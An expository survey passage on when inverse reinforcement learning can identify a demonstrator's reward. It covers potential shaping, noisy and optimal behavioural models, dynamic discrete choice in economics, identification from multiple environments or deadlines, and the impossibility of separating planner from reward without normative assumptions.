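In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) make the connection with imitation exact. They study a version of the maximum causal entropy method that looks for the reward under which the demonstrator's total, including the bonus for randomness, falls least short of the best possible total. If the method can choose the myopic reward of any policy it can represent, it is equivalent to fitting a policy directly to the demonstrated actions. The reward it returns is then the logarithm of the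 fitted policy, multiplied by the weight on randomness.

So anything such a method tells us about the reward beyond the policy itself must come from restricting which rewards it considers. A common restriction is that the reward must be a weighted sum of a few chosen features, such as speed and distance from other cars. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the demonstrations then determine the weights, except for combinations that amount to potential shaping or that affect only events of probability zero. Apart from those combinations, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The choice of features is still an assumption about the demonstrator.

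Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also extend Cao and colleagues' first theorem, which assumes finitely many states and actions, to cases such as a robot arm that can be at any angle. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, they prove that two rewards lead to the same distribution of trajectories exactly when the rewards differ only by potential shaping and by changes on a set of events that has probability zero. For example, if the arm's angle varies continuously, adding a million to the reward for being at exactly 30 degrees wouldn't affect its behaviour, because the arm has no chance of stopping at precisely that angle. The events that have probability zero are the same for every entropy-regularised agent in a given environment, so an observer can tell which changes these are without knowing the true reward.

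### What noisy and optimal policies determine

Skalse and Abate classify the ambiguity under three behavioural models, two of which are noisy. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent applies the softmax to the action values of a perfect optimiser, as if it expected to make no more mistakes after the current step. An entropy-regularised agent takes its own future randomness into account, so it may favour an action that would be second best for a perfect optimiser. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who might sensibly choose a direct train over a slightly faster route with several connections if there is a fair chance of missing one.

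Despite this difference, the two noisy models leave the same ambiguity. Either kind of policy identifies the reward up to potential shaping and *S′-redistribution*. The second kind of change arises when the reward depends on the next state $s'$ as well as on the action. Two rewards differ by S′-redistribution if they have the same average for every action in every state:

$$\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,R_1(s,a,s') = \sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,R_2(s,a,s')$$

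Suppose a courier can take a road that is clear half the time and jammed half the time. Her reward might be 10 when the road is clear and 0 when it is jammed, 5 either way, or 0 when clear and 10 when jammed. The average is 5 in each case, so an agent that maximises its expected total reward will take the road equally often. Rewards for transitions that never happen can take any value without changing the agent's behaviour. Cao and colleagues' formula describes only the average reward for each action, so it does not show this ambiguity.

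An optimal policy reveals much less about the reward. Skalse and Abate assume that the agent takes every optimal action at least some of the time. The rewards that fit, averaged over next states, are then those in the feasible reward set that put a penalty greater than zero on each action the agent never takes. This rules out a constant reward for an agent that always does the same thing, because a constant reward makes every action optimal and the agent would take each of them at least some of the time. Without this assumption, the policy does not even determine which other policies are optimal.

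### Why the ambiguity does no harm in the same environment

Skalse and Abate call the ambiguity of the noisy models "unproblematic" as long as the observer uses the reward in the environment where they learned it. They argue that every reward that fits the noisy policy ranks all possible policies in the same order. These rewards can differ by potential shaping, which shifts every policy's expected total reward by the same amount, and by S′-redistribution, which does not shift it at all. If the observer does not know $\lambda$, the rewards can also differ by a positive factor, which does not change the order either.

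The translator's myopic reward correctly predicts how she would respond to a bonus, even though it reverses her immediate preference between tired work and a break. Suppose her employer offers an extra 2 points for each hour of tired work. Adding 2 to the true reward for those hours and solving for the new policy shows that she will work in 83% of her tired hours, up from 29%. Adding 2 to the myopic reward also gives 83%. The two rewards still differ only by potential shaping after the same bonus is added to both, so they must lead to the same policy.

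Optimal behaviour does not support such predictions. In the three-state world, the rewards (0, 1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1, 0) both make it optimal always to go to B, but the first ranks always going to C above always going to A, and the second reverses that order. Skalse and Abate prove that optimal policies determine the full ranking of policies only in environments with a single state and two actions.

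The advantage of observing a noisy agent depends on the dynamics and discount factor staying the same, and on the agent choosing by the assumed rule. A reward that leads to the same behavior as the true one under the original dynamics may lead to quite different behavior when the dynamics change.

### The same problem in economics

Economists met this problem in models of *dynamic discrete choice*, where a person repeatedly picks from a few options and each choice affects later ones. A well-known example is John Rust's 1987 model of how a bus depot manager decided when to replace engines. In these models, irregular choices come from temporary influences that the person can see and the economist cannot, such as a mechanic being off sick. Under the usual assumption about how these influences vary, the choice probabilities follow the same softmax as an entropy-regularised agent's.

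Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out how far such models are from being identified. *Identifying the Discount Factor* (2016) recounts that both Rust in 1994 and Magnac and Thesmar in 2002 showed that choices and states do not determine the discount factor, which measures how much the person cares about the future, without further restrictions. The reward formula above shows why, since it works for any $\gamma$. An agent that picks action 1 four times out of five might be very patient, or it might care nothing for the future and get 1.386 more reward from action 1.

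The published version, *Identifying the discount factor* (2020), also concludes from Magnac and Thesmar's result that no choice data could falsify such a model without additional restrictions. The same is true of entropy-regularised agents, because any policy that gives every action some probability is optimal for some reward. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the agent was maximising anything.

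One way to identify the discount factor is to find something that affects a person's future payoffs but not their current ones. For instance, if engine prices are due to rise next year, a manager who replaces some engines early must care about next year to some extent.

Even when the discount factor is known, the $n$ free numbers remain. A common remedy is to fix the reward for one option at zero in every state, which supplies exactly $n$ equations. Suppose an observer sees the first translator work in 98.4% of her rested hours and 29% of her tired ones, and assumes that breaks are always worth 0. The formula then correctly gives 6 for working while rested and 1 for working while tired. But a third translator might get 5 from working while rested, 0 from a break while rested, and 2 from either activity while tired. Her choices would have the same frequencies, so the observer would calculate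 6 and 1 for her as well. The observer would then wrongly conclude that she prefers tired work to a tired break for its own sake, when she gets the same from both.

Whether such an error matters depends on what the economist wants to predict. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues point out in *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that data can identify the answer to a particular "what if" question even when they don't identify the model. The employer's question about a bonus of 2 points is an example, because all three rewards that fit the first translator's choices (her own, the myopic one and the third translator's) give the answer 83%. The paper also analyzes harder questions, including what people would do if some options were removed or new ones added.

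## Observing several environments, and using a recovered reward in a new one

The rewards that fit the first translator all predict the same response to the bonus, but they predict different responses to the builders. With the builders next door, a break no longer leaves her rested, so in a tired hour she chooses by immediate reward alone. Under her own reward, with $\lambda = 1$, she works in 73% of those hours. She would work in 29% of them under the myopic reward and 50% under the third translator's reward. An observer who had watched her only in the quiet house could not choose between these predictions, but one who also watched her after the builders arrived would see the 73%, which is enough to identify her reward up to a constant.

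### Two environments and one reward

The general result is Cao and colleagues' second theorem. Take two entropy-regularised agents that have the same reward but differ in their dynamics, their discount factors or both. (They can also be one agent before and after a change.) Write $\pi$, $T$, $\gamma$ and $v$ for the first agent's policy, dynamics, discount factor and values, and put a tilde on the same symbols for the second. Each policy gives a formula for the reward, and since the reward is the same, the two formulas must agree for every state and action:

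$$\lambda\log\pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)v(s') = \lambda\log\tilde\pi(a|s) + \tilde v(s) - \tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde T(s'|s,a)\tilde v(s')$$

The observer knows everything here except $v$ and $\tilde v$. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, this gives $nk$ linear equations in $2n$ unknowns, whereas observing a single agent gives no equations for its values.

Each agent on its own leaves the reward free to vary by potential shaping. A reward that fits both can vary only in ways that count as potential shaping for both. Cao and colleagues call the pair *value-distinguishing* if only constants do. In symbols, the equation

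$$w(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde T(s'|s,a)\tilde w(s') \quad\text{for all } s, a$$

must have no solution except those in which $w$ or $\tilde w$ is the same in every state. The theorem is that for a value-distinguishing pair, either exactly one reward fits both agents, up to a constant, or no reward does.

The translator before and after the builders is such a pair. In the tired state, both actions now lead to the same place, so the right-hand side is the same for work and for a break. The left-hand side must also be the same for both, which requires $w$ to be equal for rested and tired.

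Her reward can now be calculated. With the builders there, her log odds of working while tired are 1, so the reward for tired work must be 1 higher than for a tired break. In the quiet house, the log odds are −0.9. The difference of 1.9 is the value she gives up there by working and not being rested the next hour. Since $\gamma$ is one half, being rested in the quiet house must be worth 3.8 more than being tired. Putting that gap into the reward formula gives 6 for rested work, 1 for tired work and 0 for either kind of break, up to a constant.

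### Two discount factors

A difference in patience can do the same work as a difference in dynamics. Return to the agent that takes action 1 with probability 0.8, and suppose that X and Y are absorbing, so that the agent stays in X for ever and collects $x$ per step, or stays in Y and collects $y$. Let $d$ be the immediate reward of action 1 minus that of action 2, and let $\Delta = x - y$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, X is worth $10x$ and Y is worth $10y$, so the log odds give

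$$d + 9\Delta = 1.386$$

A second agent has the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5. It takes action 1 with probability 0.642, so its log odds are 0.586. To this agent X is worth only $2x$ and Y only $2y$, which gives

$$d + \Delta = 0.586$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $\Delta = 0.1$ and $d = 0.486$. The patient agent prefers action 1 mainly for the better future rewards available from X, while the impatient agent prefers it mainly for the immediate reward.

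If the observer had seen only the first agent and attributed its choices entirely to immediate reward, they would have expected the second agent to take action 1 in 80% of its choices. If they had attributed the first agent's choices entirely to future reward, they would have expected 54%. The solution can also be tested in a way that a single agent's choices would not allow. It predicts that a third agent with the same reward and a discount factor of 0.8 will take action 1 about 71% of the time. If the third agent does not, then either the agents do not share a reward or some other assumption is wrong.

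However, the example doesn't satisfy the theorem's condition. Neither agent ever returns to the decision state, so adding 100 to the reward of both actions there would raise both agents' totals by 100 without changing their behavior. In the definition above, $w$ and $\tilde w$ can both equal 1 in the decision state and 0 in X and Y, so neither has to be constant. The observer learns $d$ and $\Delta$ but not how the rewards in the decision state compare with $x$ and $y$. That comparison would matter if somebody added a way back from X, because the agent would then have to decide whether to take it.

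Cao and colleagues tested the theorem on the random environment with 10 states and 5 actions in which their program had found a wrong reward. They added a second policy, optimal for a discount factor of 0.25 instead of 0.95. From the same six starting points, the program recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller than before. They also prove that two different discount factors are always enough for a noisy, one-dimensional version of the linear systems that Kalman studied.

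The two agents' discount factors need to differ by a reasonable amount. If the second discount factor in the example were 0.89, the equations would contain $9\Delta$ and $8.09\Delta$. An error of 0.1 in the measured difference between the log odds would then change the estimate of $\Delta$ by 0.11, which is more than its true value. With a discount factor of 0.5, the same error changes the estimate by only about 0.01. The observer also has to know both discount factors, which can't be determined from choices alone. A visible change in the dynamics, such as the arrival of the builders, is therefore a more dependable source of evidence about people.

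### Environments designed for the purpose

An experimenter who can design the environments can identify a reward even when the agent acts optimally and so makes no informative mistakes. Amin and Singh describe a procedure for rewards that depend only on the state, which begins with a knockout tournament to find the state with the highest reward. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay put or move to the partner state. The agent's choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. One environment can test every pair at once, so each environment halves the number of candidates until one is left. A second tournament finds the state with the lowest reward.

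Next, the experimenter offers a gamble in each remaining state. The agent can stay where it is forever, or go to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and the best with probability $1-\alpha$, and stay there. If it accepts the gamble at $\alpha = 0.5$, its current state is worth no more than the midpoint between worst and best, so the experimenter raises $\alpha$ and repeats the offer. Each offer halves the range of possible values for all states at once. With 100 states, about 20 environments would locate every reward to within a hundredth of the distance between worst and best, leaving only the constant and the units unknown. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision.

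Because few experimenters can change an agent's environment so freely, Amin and Singh also consider one who must choose from a fixed set, such as the mazes that walls on a grid can make. Their greedy rule picks whichever environment is guaranteed to rule out the most remaining rewards. To rule out nearly as many rewards as the best possible strategy, it needs at most a logarithmic factor more environments. In their illustration with the squares $x$ and $y$, one rearrangement of the walls shows that $y$ is rewarding. Another shows that the agent prefers $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.8, this would mean that the reward at $y$ is more than about a fifth of the reward at $x$.

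### Checking whether the environments differ enough

An observer who cannot choose the environments needs to know whether the ones available are sufficient. The definition of value-distinguishing is awkward to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a calculation. For each action $a$, let $T_a^1$ and $T_a^2$ be its tables of dynamics in the two environments, and stack the results for all $k$ actions into one matrix:

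$$\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix}$$

Observing the two agents identifies the reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank $2n-1$, where the rank is the largest number of linearly independent rows. The required rank is one less than $2n$ because the constant remains undetermined. For three agents, a larger matrix must have rank $3n-1$. The example with X and Y has three states, so its matrix would need rank 5. It has rank 4, so the reward is not identified up to a constant.

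When only the discount factor differs, the test is simpler and easier to interpret. The differences between the rows of transition probabilities for different actions in the same state must have rank $n-1$. Each difference corresponds to a choice between possible futures, so the agent's choices must connect all the states. The example fails this condition because the agent chooses only between X and Y, and no choice involves the decision state. A way back from X to the decision state would supply the missing comparison. The same condition determines whether observing a single agent is enough when the observer already knows that the reward depends only on the state.

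Most environments in Rolland and colleagues' tests passed easily. In 100 random pairs with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, as required. On a grid of 100 squares, it was enough to observe one agent whose moves went astray 40% of the time and another whose moves went astray 20% of the time. When an observer has only estimated the dynamics, a small error can make a matrix that fails the test appear to pass, so Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin that grows with the size of the error.

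Some rewards cannot be identified no matter how many agents are observed. Suppose that part of the state, such as the weather, depends only on its own past. Someone who loves sunshine and someone indifferent to it will behave identically in every such environment, since neither can affect the weather. Economic models contain many such variables. In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates, Rolland and colleagues found a rank of 552, but identification required 799.

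Predicting behaviour in a new environment can require less than identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward that fits two agents gives the right policy in a third environment if and only if observing an agent there would not narrow down the reward further. The firm meets this condition. Observing it at volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04 was enough to predict its investment at a volatility of 0.6, but not to identify its reward. On a grid with wind, observing four agents facing different winds was enough to predict behaviour under a new wind, and observing more agents did not improve the prediction. When the researchers also assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of its output, remaining capital and investment, observing it in two environments identified the weights exactly.

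### An agent with a deadline

Observing one agent in one environment can sometimes replace observing several agents or environments, if the agent has a deadline. When an entropy-regularised agent has one step left, its choices depend only on immediate reward. When it has ten steps left, they also depend on where each action leads. Its choices in the same state therefore change as the deadline approaches, much as they would if its discount factor changed.

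*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) works out when an agent's behavior is enough to identify its reward, assuming that actions have deterministic outcomes and that the reward does not change with time. The probability of each trajectory is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the relative frequencies of two trajectories from the same starting state give the difference between their total rewards. This can fail when outcomes are random. If every action leads to every state with equal probability, the agent chooses each action equally often, whether one state has a reward 10 higher than the others or all states have the same reward.

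The totals determine the reward for each action in each state only if the trajectories are varied enough. Suppose a mouse on a chequered floor must move to a neighbouring square at every step, and rewards are not discounted. Adding 1 to the reward on black squares and subtracting 1 on white ones changes the total by the same amount for every route of a given length from the same square, because the colours alternate. If the mouse can also stand still, it can collect the extra 1 repeatedly on a black square, so the change affects its behaviour and the observer can detect it.

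Kim and colleagues prove that this is the only obstacle when every action in every state can eventually follow every other. Given a long enough deadline, the reward is then identifiable up to a constant if and only if the lengths of the possible cycles have no common divisor greater than 1. This condition holds if even one action leaves the agent in the same state, so they advise a neuroscientist studying mice to build a maze in which the mouse can stay put. They also show that a deadline is long enough if it is twice the number of steps after which the agent could be taking any action in any state.

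Cao and colleagues extend the result to random outcomes. Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) give a fast computational test for such cases in *Learning True Objectives*. They applied it to a five-by-five grid with a deadline of 15 steps, where each move succeeded 90% of the time. The reward was identifiable up to a constant from any starting square, but not after they removed the possibility of staying in place.

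These results depend heavily on the assumption that the reward does not change with time. If it can change at every step, the observer cannot tell whether an agent chooses differently near its deadline because little time is left or because its reward has changed. Any values before the deadline then fit the policy, as they did without a deadline. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this ambiguity by assuming that the reward is sparse or has a low-rank structure.

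### Learning in one environment and predicting in another

A reward recovered from only one environment with no deadline can become useless after a small change in the dynamics. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward learned under one set of dynamics may have the wrong optimal policies under any other, whether the observed agent is a perfect optimiser or either kind of noisy agent. They also measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where rewards that rank all policies in opposite orders are at distance 1. Whatever policy the observer saw, some of the rewards that fit it are at distance 1 from each other under the new dynamics, even if the dynamics change only slightly and in only one state.

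The proof uses rewards that depend on the next state. Suppose the courier gets 0 for staying at home, 1,005 for a clear road and −995 for a jammed one. If the road is clear half the time, driving is worth 5 on average. It is also worth 5 to a second courier who gets −995 for a clear road and 1,005 for a jammed one, so the two behave identically. If the road is instead clear 51% of the time, driving is worth 25 to the first courier and −15 to the second, so only the first still drives. However small the change in traffic, some pair of rewards is extreme enough to make the couriers behave differently, because the original behaviour does not limit how extreme the rewards can be.

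Skalse and Abate prove a matching result for discount factors. It requires that the agent's actions affect what happens next, but not that rewards depend on the next state. In the example, the first agent's choices between X and Y fit any $\Delta$, as long as $d = 1.386 - 9\Delta$. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.5, an observer who guessed $\Delta = 1$ would predict that it almost never takes action 1, while one who guessed $\Delta = -1$ would predict that it almost always does. The agent actually takes that action 64% of the time.

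These worst-case results show that some rewards that fit the observations transfer badly, but not that an algorithm will return one of them. Skalse and Abate note that an algorithm that prefers simple or sparse rewards may do well if the true reward is likely to be simple or sparse. It is reasonable to rule out an implausible reward, such as one under which a courier loves traffic jams, but doing so relies on the observer's background knowledge.

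Cao and colleagues' theorem is consistent with all this because it uses two environments and assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action. Rolland and colleagues assume the same, including in their successful predictions about the firm. Under that assumption, driving has one fixed reward however often the road jams. The assumption loses no generality with one environment, but it does with two. If the courier minds jams, her average reward for driving changes with the traffic, so no single number is correct in both environments, even though her preferences are the same. An observer who applied the theorem anyway might find that no reward fits, or might recover a wrong one.

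More environments can help here too. If driving is worth 5 on average when the road is clear half the time and 6 when it is clear 60% of the time, the courier must get 10 for a clear road and 0 for a jammed one. If the road can also be closed, the observer has three unknown rewards and needs a third mixture of conditions to find them.

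## When the demonstrator's rationality is unknown

Every result so far assumes that the observer knows how the agent chooses. The couriers' observer knows that they pursue what they want perfectly or by a softmax rule, even if the observer doesn't know what that is. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumed that the student chose well, apart from some random noise, might conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline. A better explanation is the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take.

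An observer who doesn't know what mistakes a person makes has to use the same behaviour to infer both the person's reward and how they make choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that an observer cannot separate the two from behaviour alone, even by preferring simple explanations.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$. $R$ is a reward function, and the *planner* $p$ is a function that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains everything about how well or badly the person pursues what they want, including foresight, forgetfulness and bias. The person's policy is

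$$\pi = p(R)$$

The observer knows $\pi$ completely but sees neither $p$ nor $R$. A pair $(p, R)$ is *compatible* with the behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$. The behavioural models in the earlier sections are planners that the observer assumed in advance.

Without such an assumption, every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores its input and always returns $\pi$. Ng and Russell's inequalities, by contrast, ruled out half of the rewards in the two-state world. An assistant also can't hedge against not knowing the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that whatever the assistant does, under some reward it will fall short of the best outcome by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

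Some of the compatible pairs are plainly absurd. Let $R_\pi$ be the reward that gives 1 for doing what the person in fact does in each state, and 0 for anything else. Three *degenerate pairs* fit any behaviour:

- a perfect maximiser of $R_\pi$;
- a perfect minimiser of $-R_\pi$;
- an indifferent planner, which returns $\pi$ for every reward, together with a reward of zero everywhere.

The first translator works when rested and takes a break when tired. If she is a maximiser, her only wish is to do exactly that. If she is a minimiser, she hates doing exactly that and always acts against her own wishes. If she is an indifferent planner, she wants nothing and acts out of habit.

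Reversing both the planner and the reward in the correct pair gives another alternative, which is less obviously absurd. For any planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that treats each reward as $p$ would treat its negative. Then $-p$ applied to $-R$ gives the same policy as $p$ applied to $R$. If the translator perfectly maximises a reward of 6 for rested work, 1 for tired work and 0 for breaks, she also perfectly minimises a reward of −6, −1 and 0. An assistant that accepted the reversed pair and tried to help her would maximise $-R$, which minimises her actual reward.

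### Why more environments do not help

Watching the translator after the builders arrived was enough to identify her reward up to a constant when the observer knew the planner, but it isn't enough when the planner is unknown. A planner that minimises rewards of −6, −1 and 0 behaves exactly like one that maximises 6, 1 and 0, both after the builders arrive and in every other environment. Shah and colleagues note that the observer can't rule out this reversed pair of planner and reward even by assuming that people plan in the same way across similar environments. The observer can't rule out the indifferent planner either, as long as it can return a different policy for each environment.

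The hypothesis that the translator maximises $R_\pi$ is easier to refute. If $R_\pi$ gives her 1 for taking a break while tired, the hypothesis predicts that she will keep taking breaks after the builders arrive, but in fact she works. The observer can keep this pair only by treating the builders as part of the state, so that $R_\pi$ can favour breaks in a quiet house and work in a noisy one. Armstrong and Mindermann's framework allows this, because a state can include the whole history. Objecting that the translator doesn't care about builders for their own sake is reasonable, but it assumes something about what she wants, which is what the observer was trying to find out.

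### Why simplicity does not help

The obvious response is to choose the simplest compatible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, $K$, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Their argument has three steps.

1. A program that outputs any compatible pair becomes a program for the policy if we add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward.
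2. A program for the policy becomes a program for any of the degenerate pairs with a few more instructions. To compute $R_\pi$ for a state and an action, for instance, run the policy on the state and return 1 if it picks that action and 0 if it does not.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest compatible pair, whatever that pair is:

$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(\text{simplest compatible pair}) + c$$

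The constant $c$ is the length of the added instructions. Reversing a pair also adds very little length, since it takes only two minus signs. Reversing it again restores the original, so neither version can be much simpler than the other.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the correct planner and reward, which would make that pair the simplest. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the added instructions are short. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition, although there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Designing a language to favour the correct pair would require already knowing that pair.

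Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Favouring simple rewards also leads to the indifferent planner, whose reward is zero, and favouring simple planners leads to the maximiser of $R_\pi$. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a pair that uses the indifferent planner in half of the states and the maximiser in the other half.

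### Does the correct pair lose or tie?

The inequality shows that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as possible. It doesn't establish whether the correct pair is too, but Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is not. A reasonable account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Researchers have found systematic differences between American and Indian explanations of the same behaviour, and some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. If what counts as a mistake depends on who is judging, an account of someone's biases contains information about whoever wrote it that is not in the policy.

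The disagreements are better evidence for the conjecture than the biases are. A person's policy already includes what they would pay for chocolate after seeing each number, and the shortest program that computes this may be one that uses a taste for chocolate and a bias. One could use the same construction in physics, adding instructions that replace the laws and the initial conditions with a single "law" that states everything that happens. This law would be nearly as simple as the real laws, which are also close to the minimum complexity because they are a short way to generate the data. If something like a reward and a planner generates human behaviour, the correct pair might likewise be about as simple as the degenerate ones.

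A small difference in length can still be decisive for an observer who assigns probabilities by simplicity. Under the usual rule, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so ten bits make a difference of about a thousand to one. Armstrong and Mindermann's constant could easily be larger than ten bits, so they need the conjecture as well as the inequality to establish that a simplicity rule would choose a degenerate pair.

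The reversed pair is a more serious problem because it does not depend on the conjecture. Either the correct pair or its reverse can be a few bits shorter, depending on how the language writes minus signs and whether its basic operation is maximising or minimising, neither of which has anything to do with the person.

### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgments often agree. The impossibility result applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. These *normative assumptions*, as Armstrong and Mindermann call them, are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would make it possible to infer the rest.

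One possible assumption is that people come close to getting what they want. This excludes the reversed pair and the minimiser of $-R_\pi$, but not the maximiser of $R_\pi$, who gets exactly what she wants, or the person who wants nothing and so never falls short. Excluding those two requires a further assumption about the reward, for example that it isn't zero and doesn't consist of a list of the person's own habits.

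Another possible assumption is that the observer already knows what the person wants in some tasks. If we know that the translator wants to win at chess, we can infer from her games how far ahead she plans, and use that to interpret what she does at work. Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, so this may only work when the tasks are similar.

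Shah and colleagues tested both assumptions on simulated agents with biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness, using a neural network to learn the planner. Learning the planner could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. But replacing an exact planner with the network, which only approximates one, reduced accuracy by more than learning the bias improved it. They conclude that, for the foreseeable future, methods will need to combine learning from data with what is already known about human biases.

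A person's preferences can be easier to infer if they have a known bias than if they are rational. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two prizes is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which prize is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger prize. But the observer has to know that the person is an optimist, and psychologists usually establish such biases by assuming that they know what their subjects want, such as more money.

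Asking people what they want still requires an assumption about how their answers relate to their reward. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, saying "I would like a break" is one more action that a planner has to account for, and someone who minimised her own reward would say it when she wanted to keep working. The assumption that people usually mean what they say is a good one, but it is only roughly true. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of the questions changes what people report about their values, and that people overlook their own biases.

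Evidence about a person's internal reasoning can add information that the policy doesn't contain. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but Bob is playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and think, judging by the cards, that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he does have them. The two rewards are exact opposites here, and her call fits both. If we could read the procedure in her head, we could see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, but only if we knew which part of the procedure represented the cards. Steven Byrnes made this point to Armstrong in an online discussion, where he guessed that even a perfect model of the brain would not help without a function that reads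 beliefs, preferences and biases from it.

### A model that is nearly right

Most observers do have a roughly correct behavioural model, and they need to know whether a small error in it leads to a small error in the inferred reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) answers this using the scale from the previous section, on which rewards that rank all policies in opposite orders are 1 apart and largely unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart.

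For the two noisy models, they show that the error in the inferred reward is guaranteed to stay within $\epsilon$ if and only if, for every reward $R$, a demonstrator with reward $R$ behaves exactly as the model predicts for some reward within $\epsilon$ of $R$. In other words, the demonstrator can depart from the model only in ways that look like a slight change of reward.

An error in $\lambda$ always meets this condition, because it only rescales the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer needs only the right optimal policies, the Boltzmann-rational model works for any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Even by this weaker standard, the model of perfect optimality fails if the demonstrator departs from it at all.

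No continuous behavioural model is robust to even arbitrarily small errors in the policy. An agent that works in 50.1% of its tired hours may have the opposite preferences to one that works in 49.9% of them, and a tiny error in the observed frequency could turn one into the other. This is less serious than it sounds, because the scale ignores the strength of preferences and counts the reversal of a very slight preference as a complete error, even though the reversal would matter little to the agent. Considering only large rewards does not remove the problem, because potential shaping can make a reward large without strengthening any preference between policies.

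### A wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics

An error in the discount factor can matter more. Suppose the translator can study this year, at a cost of 89, for a certificate that will be worth 100 to her next year. Her discount factor is 0.9 and $\lambda$ is 1. Studying is worth $0.9 \times 100 - 89 = 1$ to her, so she chooses it 73% of the time. An observer knows the value of the certificate but not the cost, and assumes a discount factor of 0.95. Studying must still be worth 1 to explain the 73%, so the observer infers a cost of $0.95 \times 100 - 1 = 94$.

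The observer can't detect the mistake while using 0.95, because the wrong reward and the wrong discount factor together predict the right behaviour. But if an assistant combines the inferred penalty for studying with her true discount factor, it calculates that studying is worth $90 - 94 = -4$ to her. It therefore advises her against studying, which she wants to do, and predicts that she would choose it only 2% of the time.

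The error of 5 is the 0.05 mistake in the discount factor multiplied by the later reward of 100. With a certificate worth 10 and a cost of 8, the error would be 0.5 and the advice would still be right. If the observer knew neither number, the inferred later reward could be arbitrarily large, and so could the error. This is why Skalse and Abate can prove that no mistake in the discount factor is small enough to guarantee an error below 0.5 on their scale. The theorem applies to all three standard models if the agent's actions affect what happens next.

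Published estimates of people's discount factors vary widely, and there may be no correct value to find. No single discount factor fits the people Shah and colleagues describe, who prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days but take the \$100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

Skalse and Abate prove the same result for an observer who is wrong about the dynamics. Their example is a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right is equally likely to go straight or along either diagonal. One reward might give 1 for any move to the right, and another might give −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Trying to move right earns an average of 1 under either reward, so both lead to the same behaviour. An observer who thought the agent always went straight could conclude that it liked going straight right, even though the second reward penalizes that move.

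Observers can often estimate the true dynamics by counting outcomes, but a person's choices depend on what they believe the dynamics are. The graduate student acted on a false belief about how quickly work turns into a finished paper. More data on how long papers take would improve the observer's estimate, but it would not reveal what the student had expected.

Like the results on transfer to new environments, these theorems describe the worst case. In the certificate example, a firm limit on how much the certificate could be worth would also limit the error. Experiments are somewhat more encouraging. Chan and colleagues found that a wrong model of human biases could lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but a more accurate model could reduce them.

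## The implicit reward of a fine-tuned model relative to its starting model

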